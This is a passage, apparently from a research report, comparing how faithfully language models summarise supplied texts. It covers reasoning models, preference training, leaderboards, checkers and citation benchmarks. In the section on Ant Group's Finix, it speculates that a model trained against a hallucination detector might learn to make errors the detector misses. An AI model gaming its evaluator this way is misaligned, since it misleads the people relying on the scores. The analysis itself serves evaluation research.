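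Reward-based training doesn't always make a model less accurate. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models with direct-answer counterparts on factual questions. DeepSeek trained R1 on worked examples as well as rewards, and it answered 28.5% of a hard test correctly, compared with 23.8% for its direct-answer counterpart, V3. Models trained with rewards alone mostly did worse than the models they started from. One scored 34.4% on an easier test, where its starting model had scored 54.5%.

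This doesn't necessarily contradict Vectara's results, because the tests reward different behaviour. The easier test, TriviaQA, normally supplies a Wikipedia excerpt with each question, but Yao and colleagues removed the excerpt to test what the models could recall. R1 recalled facts better, and in its summaries it added facts that weren't in the text. A developer who looked only at the recall test would conclude that training had reduced hallucination.

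Vectara's leaderboard also suggests that the details of training matter. Google's experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash had a hallucination rate of 1.3%, and its thinking version had a rate of 1.8%. The gap was much larger between Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, at 3.0%, and its reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, at 16.1%.

#### Errors in the model's thinking

A reasoning model has both the document and its own thinking in context when it writes a summary. If the thinking contains an unsupported detail, the model may later treat it as if it came from the document. Ahdritz and Kleiman saw this happen with the grant programme that Gemini 2.5 Pro took from fan fiction. *GRACE* (2026) studies such errors by labelling each reasoning step as faithful or unfaithful to the supplied text.

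If unsupported details in R1's thinking cause the errors in its summaries, another model that uses the same thinking should make similar errors. Vectara tried this by putting R1's thinking into V3's prompt and telling V3 to use it when writing the summary. In a separate test, it told V3 to think step by step:

| System | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| R1 | 14.3% |
| V3 | 3.9% |
| V3 with R1's thinking | 3.3% |
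| V3 told to think step by step | 1.5% |

V3 did not pick up R1's errors when it was given R1's thinking. Its error rate fell slightly, by about six summaries in roughly 1,000, which could be chance. The improvement from step-by-step thinking is about 24 summaries, which is less likely to be chance. R1's errors therefore seem to come more from how it turns the document and its thinking into a summary than from the thinking itself.

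For this one pair of models, this is good but not conclusive evidence against the explanation. V3 may have relied on the document and made little use of notes it hadn't written. HHEM also missed a substantial number of V3's errors in the human check, and Vectara didn't report whether the new prompts made the summaries shorter or changed how much they copied.

Yao and colleagues found that a model's final answer sometimes doesn't match the reasoning before it. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* found that Gemini and two open models often identified a conflict between the document and their knowledge while thinking, but didn't mention it to the user. The final text may therefore leave out errors made in the thinking, but it may also leave out useful warnings.

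Tests that compare reasoning models with the models they came from can't show whether reasoning itself is the cause, because the reasoning models also had extra training. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) reports that eight reasoning models described images less faithfully than the direct-answer models they came from. It attributes this to the reasoning approach, but the extra training could also have caused it. *PhantomBench* found more hallucination in reasoning models than in direct-answer ones on questions about things that don't exist, but allowing a model to reason for longer didn't increase it, which suggests that training is the cause.

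#### What people prefer

Developers also train models on preferences. A person, or a model trained to imitate people's choices, picks the better of two answers, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. A rater who hasn't read the melatonin report may prefer "Melatonin helps patients with insomnia fall asleep sooner" to a sentence about 40 adults, four weeks and a 12-minute difference. If raters often choose this way, a model could learn to leave out a finding's limits even though it can identify them.

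The overgeneralised summaries of science fit this explanation. The newer of two Llama models of the same size broadened findings far more often, but their training differed in too many other ways to identify preference training as the cause. Shi and colleagues suggest that preference data may contain too few examples in which declining to answer is the better choice, but their experiments didn't test this. A direct test would compare one model's summaries of the same papers before and after preference training, with judges checking both sets against the papers.

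Preference training could also make models more faithful. A rater who reads the document first might reject the sweeping sentence about melatonin, so the effect should depend on what raters see and how carefully they check. A preference for confident generalisations also can't explain all of R1's additions, since calling *Rio* "animated" makes the summary neither more confident nor more general. Vectara describes R1 as "overhelping", which fits the behaviour but doesn't explain it. The company guesses that something in R1's training is responsible.

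### Should a true addition count as an error?

In Vectara's sample, R1 and V3 look about equally faithful if benign additions are acceptable, and very different if they aren't.

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) argues that a faithful model should answer a question when the supplied text contains enough evidence and decline when it doesn't. A correct answer without enough evidence still counts as a failure, because the model may have relied on its memory. FaithBench is more lenient towards additions that readers would accept or welcome, and Maynez and colleagues were more lenient towards true additions.

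How strictly a summary should keep to its source depends on what the summary is for. Someone who has never heard of *Weekly Idol* gains from learning that it is South Korean and loses very little. But suppose a researcher uses a model to summarise 50 melatonin trials, and the model adds a well-known side effect to its summaries of ten trials that didn't report it. The side effect may be real, but the researcher would wrongly count those ten trials as evidence for it.

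In another of Vectara's examples, police found plants in what they called an elaborate grow house and arrested a man there. R1's summary described the plants as cannabis, a detail that wasn't in the passage but that Vectara found to be correct. Most readers would have guessed the same, but a newspaper reporting the arrest would need a source other than this passage to name the drug.

A reader also can't tell a true addition from a false one from the summary alone. If a contract doesn't mention a notice period, a model might add the usual 30 days, which is right for many contracts but could be a costly mistake in this one. Knowledge from training also goes out of date. A model that adds the chief executive's name to a summary of a company's announcement this week may name the person who has just left.

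A model can give background to readers who want it, as long as it keeps that background separate from what the source says. A summary of the melatonin report could end with a separate line, "Background, not from the report: the pineal gland produces melatonin." This would help a newcomer without confusing a doctor about what the trial found.

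## Can capability and faithfulness come apart?

More capable models are not always more faithful to their sources, but capability and faithfulness are related. Across ten reasoning models, factual knowledge scores correlate only weakly with scores for faithfulness to a supplied text, and the correlation changes drastically if two models are removed. Within one family of small models, however, increasing model size improved faithfulness much more than special training did.

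### Do the rankings agree?

The obvious test is to compare models' ranking by general capability with their ranking by hallucination rate. For each model, both scores have to come from the same version at the same thinking setting. On short articles, GPT-5's hallucination rate was more than three times as high with minimal thinking as with high thinking, so mixing settings could change a model's rank considerably.

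Capability scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one index. It scores Gemini 2.5 Pro at 146 (range 143 to 152) and Gemini 3 Flash at 151 (range 146 to 158). The ranges overlap so much that either model could be the more capable one.

The University of Hong Kong's ranking avoids mismatched settings because each model's factual and faithful scores come from the same study. But the factual score measures something narrower than general capability. HKU Business School's *Beware AI's Tall Tales* reports that the study tested models in a Chinese-language context. The order might differ in English.

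The table covers ten reasoning models: the seven in the ranking's top 12 and three ranked lower. Models with equal scores share the average of their ranks.

| Model | Factual score | Faithful score | Factual rank | Faithful rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus (Thinking) | 73 | 92 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-5 (Thinking) | 72 | 100 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Grok 4 | 71 | 80 | 3 | 7 | 16 |
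| Doubao 1.5 Pro (Thinking) | 60 | 84 | 4 | 5.5 | 2.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57 | 84 | 5 | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 3 (Thinking) | 55 | 76 | 6 | 8.5 | 6.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52 | 68 | 7 | 10 | 9 |
| o3 | 49 | 100 | 8 | 1.5 | 42.25 |
| o4-mini | 44 | 96 | 9 | 3 | 36 |
| Grok 3 (Thinking) | 29 | 76 | 10 | 8.5 | 2.25 |

The squared differences add up to 123.5. With n models, the rank correlation is:

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 123.5 / (10 × 99) = 0.25

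A value of 1 would mean that the two orders are identical, and −1 would mean that one is the reverse of the other. With ten models, chance is an unlikely explanation only if the correlation reaches about 0.65, so 0.25 is no evidence of a relationship. The 0.25 is close to the correlation of 0.33 between scores on FACTS Grounding and scores on questions answered from memory.

The result depends heavily on which models are included. The correlation is 0.86 among the eight models other than o3 and o4-mini, but −0.14 among the seven from the top 12. Including only top models tends to lower the correlation because the ranking averages the two scores. A model with a poor factual score, like o4-mini, reaches the top only if its faithful score is very high, while models that do poorly on both are left out.

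The choice of faithfulness test matters just as much. Both o3 and o4-mini did badly on FACTS Grounding. If the table ranked them ninth and tenth for faithfulness, the correlation would be 0.85.

FaithJudge, the judge that learns from human annotations, ranks the models differently. In the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster*, the May 2025 version of R1 has a hallucination rate of 9.8%, lower than GPT-4.1's 11.9%. In the Hong Kong ranking, R1 scores well below GPT-4.1 for faithfulness, 68 compared with 80, though that ranking may have used an earlier version of R1. Size is also a poor predictor of hallucination rate in the poster. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, has a rate of 17.0%, lower than the 20.7% for Qwen2.5 with 72 billion.

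### Training small models to be faithful

If faithfulness can vary separately from capability, developers should be able to train for it directly. *TrueBrief*, by researchers at JPMorgan Chase, tried this on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers took good summaries of news articles and made an unfaithful copy of each. First, a program picked out names, dates and similar details, and a language model replaced them with similar but false ones. Then a model reworded one or more sentences and added details that the article didn't contain. The copies kept the style of the originals so that the Qwen models would learn to avoid the errors rather than a particular style.

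The training method, direct preference optimisation, makes the good summary more probable and the corrupted one less probable, compared with the model before training. For each pair, it minimises this loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(new P(good) / old P(good)) − log(new P(bad) / old P(bad))])

P is the probability that the model assigns to a summary after reading the article, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, which was 0.5 here, controls how strongly a change in probability affects the loss. At the start, the new and old probabilities are equal and the loss is 0.69. If the good summary becomes twice as probable and the bad one half as probable, the loss falls to 0.41.

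The researchers compared this with ordinary fine-tuning, which uses only the good summaries. GPT-4o measured claim precision and rated completeness from 1 to 5:

| Parameters | Claim precision, untrained | Ordinary fine-tuning | Preference training | Completeness, untrained and preference-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 74% | 75% | 77% | 2.57 and 2.66 |
| 1.5 billion | 81% | 84% | 86% | 3.22 and 3.20 |
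| 3 billion | 91% | 93% | 93% | 3.30 and 3.43 |
| 7 billion | 95% | 96% | 96% | 3.30 and 3.80 |

(Another table in the paper gives the untrained 0.5-billion model 72% and the fine-tuned one 73%.)

Preference training made every model more faithful, and completeness stayed level or rose, so the models did not improve simply by leaving things out. But size had a much larger effect. Every preference-trained model was still less faithful than the next larger model without preference training. At the smallest size, preference training removed about one in eight unsupported claims, while going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters without it removed four in five.

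This is some of the clearest evidence that capability helps, because the models belong to one family and were tested the same way. But it covers only very small models, and the gains from size were already shrinking by 7 billion parameters. Further progress may also be hard to detect with GPT-4o as the judge. It gave an average claim precision of only 97% to a separate set of summaries in which people had found no errors, so a score of 96% leaves little room to improve.

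Even the advantage of preference training over ordinary fine-tuning disappeared at 3 billion parameters. At 0.5 billion, the advantage was two points, but the preference-trained model's score had a standard deviation of four points, so the gain could be due to chance.

The choice of bad examples may matter more. When the corrupted summaries contained only swapped details, the smallest model scored 71%. Adding one reworded sentence with invented material raised this to 77%, but rewording half or more of the sentences brought it back to 71%. The researchers suggest that heavy rewriting makes the bad summaries differ in style, which is easier for the model to learn than faithfulness. Using one bad summary for each good one worked better than using three.

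*TrueBrief* did not test the models' general abilities before and after training. There is no obvious reason why learning to reject corrupted news summaries would make a model better at mathematics or programming, so the small gain in faithfulness probably came without a matching gain in capability.

### Ant Group's Finix

Finix-S1-32B, from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, came first on both of Vectara's leaderboards, though it has only 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models. Its hallucination rate on the older leaderboard was 0.6% in August 2025, according to a copy kept by Ecosyste.ms, which catalogues open-source projects. It summarized 99.8% of the documents and averaged 87 words per summary, so it didn't win by refusing documents or writing very little.

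That first place is weak evidence on its own, because Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.0 Flash was only 0.1 percentage points behind, or about one summary in 1,000. Vectara's newer, harder leaderboard is better evidence. Finix led it with a hallucination rate of 1.8%, compared with 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the leader at launch. Over 7,731 articles, that is a difference of more than 100 summaries.

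The leaderboard doesn't show why Finix scores so well. Ant Group may have trained it to stay close to a supplied text, which would matter in finance, where an invented figure could be costly. But if the training rewarded summaries that Vectara's HHEM or a similar detector rated as faithful, Finix might have learned both to be faithful and to make errors the detector misses.

Correcting the measured rate for detector errors shows how much this could matter. Suppose that HHEM wrongly flags 0.5% of Finix's faithful summaries. If it catches 80% of the unfaithful ones, a measured rate of 1.8% corresponds to a true rate of 1.6%. If training against a similar detector has left mostly errors that HHEM misses, so that it catches only 30%, the same measured rate corresponds to a true rate of 4.4%. The error rates assumed for HHEM are illustrative. A second, unrelated judge or a few hundred human labels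 would show whether Finix's lead is real, and neither would require access to its training data.

### Stricter prompts and second drafts

People who can't train a model can change its instructions or have it check its work. The measured effects of prompts are large but unpredictable, and a prompt that helps with one model or kind of error may make another worse. Asking for accuracy made Claude 3.5 Sonnet overgeneralise somewhat less but nearly doubled DeepSeek's overgeneralisations. Step-by-step instructions cut DeepSeek-V3's hallucination rate by more than half on Vectara's short articles, but made DeepSeek overgeneralise more often in summaries of medical research.

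Fan and colleagues argue that faithfulness to a supplied text is closely tied to following instructions, because a model has to keep to the text when told to. On this view, a less knowledgeable model can be more faithful than a knowledgeable one if it follows that instruction better. Their argument doesn't explain why explicitly asking for accuracy would backfire, unless the models understood the request differently from the researchers.

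Criticising and revising its own summaries lowered GPT-4.1's average SummaC score, even though the model could compare each claim with the source. A model that misunderstood the document while writing may misunderstand it again while checking, and its own draft may also mislead it. In the multi-turn conversations that Fan and colleagues studied, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in models' first answers reappeared in later ones.

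#### Does a stronger checker help?

A more capable checker could catch more errors. *TrueBrief* lists results for several checkers on human-labelled summaries, about 22% of which contained unsupported text:

| Checker | Unfaithful summaries caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with a prompt | 89% | 23% |
| GPT-4 Turbo with a prompt | 97% | 31% |
| Llama 2 13B trained to detect errors | 54% | 64% |
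| Llama 3 8B trained to detect errors | 59% | 77% |

The more capable GPT-4 Turbo caught more errors than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a larger share of its flags were correct. GPT-3.5 Turbo's flags were correct about as often as if it had picked summaries at random. But the two small trained models raised far fewer false alarms than GPT-4 Turbo, though they missed many errors.

Which checker is better for revision depends on what happens to the summaries it flags. Take 1,000 summaries, of which 220 are unfaithful, and suppose that the reviser fixes 80% of the real errors that the checker catches. GPT-4 Turbo would catch 213 unfaithful summaries and wrongly flag about 475 faithful ones. The trained Llama 3 model would catch 130 and wrongly flag about 39. The outcome then depends on how often the reviser introduces an error into a summary that had none:

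| Faithful summaries damaged when wrongly flagged | Still unfaithful with GPT-4 Turbo as checker | Still unfaithful with the trained Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73 | 118 |
| 20% | 144 | 124 |

The checker that flags almost everything is clearly better than the small trained checker when the reviser is careful, but slightly worse when the reviser is careless. Capability might therefore help most in revision, if a stronger model is better at recognising false alarms and leaving correct sentences alone. The damage rates here are assumptions, and a test would also need to measure completeness, since a reviser can resolve any flagged claim by deleting it.

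A small model's internal signals may also reveal its errors. *TrueBrief* trained a simple classifier on the probabilities that different layers of the model gave to each word, and on how much of the model's attention went to the article rather than to what it had already written. The published figures imply balanced accuracies of about 78%, 61% and 67% for the three sizes tested, from smallest to largest, so accuracy did not decline steadily with size. *TrueBrief* concludes that self-detection gets harder as models grow, because the combined score for precision and recall fell from 0.81 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.56 at 3 billion. But that score depends on how common errors are, and the smallest model made far more of them.

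### Answering from memory

Many claims about whether newer models "hallucinate less" come from tests that give the model no document. One of the best known is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It tests whether a model can answer correctly and whether it declines to answer when it can't.

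Its hallucination rate has an unusual definition. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, defines it as:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

The formula excludes correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to answer correctly, rather than how often its answers are wrong. Artificial Analysis also gives a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

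Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46, so about 22% of its answers must be wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, from which its other figures follow:

| Per 1,000 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 680 | about 585 |
| Wrong | about 220 | about 45 |
| Partly correct or not attempted | about 100 | about 370 |
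| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gets more questions right than any other model in the test, although its 69% hallucination rate alone could suggest that it gets most of them wrong. It gives about five times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon because it attempts far more of the questions it can't answer. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its net score is outside the top three, which implies that it answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

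The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 500 questions right and 220 wrong, and declines 280. Its hallucination rate is 220 out of the 500 questions it didn't get right, or 44%. If it then learns the answers to 180 of the questions it declined, its rate rises to 220 out of 320, or 69%, although it still gives 220 wrong answers.

A comparison over time also has to use the same questions. When Artificial Analysis created version 1.1, it removed questions that had become too easy, so most models' net scores fell even though the models hadn't changed.

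Knowledge and caution on this test are both different from faithfulness. A model could decline every question it was unsure of and still add the pineal gland to a summary of the melatonin report, because that fact is true and the model is sure of it. In the Hong Kong ranking, o3 showed the opposite combination, scoring 49 for factual answers and 100 for faithful ones.

General rankings can also mix the two. Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a widely used measure of capability, takes 10% of its score from accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% from avoiding hallucination on it, according to Raschka (2026). A model can therefore rise in the index by declining more questions. This overlap makes comparing the index with AA-Omniscience partly circular. Comparing it with a summarisation test avoids the problem because the tasks are different.

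### When a model has to cite its sources

HalluHard, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues, tests something between recall and summarisation. It has 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming, and a language model simulates a user who asks two follow-up questions. Except in programming, a claim fails if its citation is wrong or the cited source doesn't support it.

Larger models did better in all three families that Fan and colleagues compared. These are the average hallucination rates without web search:

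| Family | From smaller to larger |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | nano 85.1%, mini 75.9%, full model 71.8% |
| Claude 4.5 | Haiku 79.5%, Sonnet 65.6%, Opus 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 | Flash 69.5%, Pro 61.9% |

The averages combine two measures, because the programming rate counts whole responses and the other rates count claims. They also hide large differences between subjects. On legal questions, the rate fell from 77.3% for GPT-5 nano to 52.8% for the full GPT-5, but on medical guidelines it fell only from 95.3% to 92.8%. Greater capability may help a model recall well-known cases but give it little detailed knowledge of documents that rarely appear in its training data.

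A smaller experiment supports this. Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about artworks and papers, some real but obscure and others invented. The models declined questions about the invented items more often than questions about the real ones. They may have just enough information about an obscure paper to attempt a guess.

#### What search repaired

Web search should remove much of the need to remember. It cut the average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 with thinking. It did not help everywhere: GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions rose slightly, as did Claude's on programming. For the research questions, Fan and colleagues reported separately how often the reference was wrong and how often the source failed to support the claim:

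| Model | Wrong reference, without and with search | Unsupported content, without and with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 28.1% and 6.4% | 73.8% and 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% and 7.0% | 83.9% and 29.5% |

Search removed about four-fifths of the wrong references from both models, but only 30% of GPT-5.2's unsupported content and 65% of Claude's. Unsupported content was much more common to begin with, so the comparison is different in percentage points. For Claude, unsupported content fell by 54 points and wrong references by 32. For GPT-5.2, both fell by about 22 points.

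When models can search, most of the remaining failures are claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, but claimed that the test covers knowledge that changes over time, whereas the paper emphasises that the answers should not change. A reader who checked only that the paper exists would miss the error.

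This apparent unfaithfulness may have arisen because the models hadn't read the passages that would have corrected them. Fan and colleagues note that the models couldn't open linked PDF files, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. A model that saw only a short extract in the search results might have filled in the rest from memory, whereas the judge could read the full paper. Claude also cited more encyclopaedic sources and GPT-5.2 more research papers, so Claude's larger improvement may be due to its choice of sources rather than more faithful use of them. Giving both models the full text of the same papers would remove both differences.
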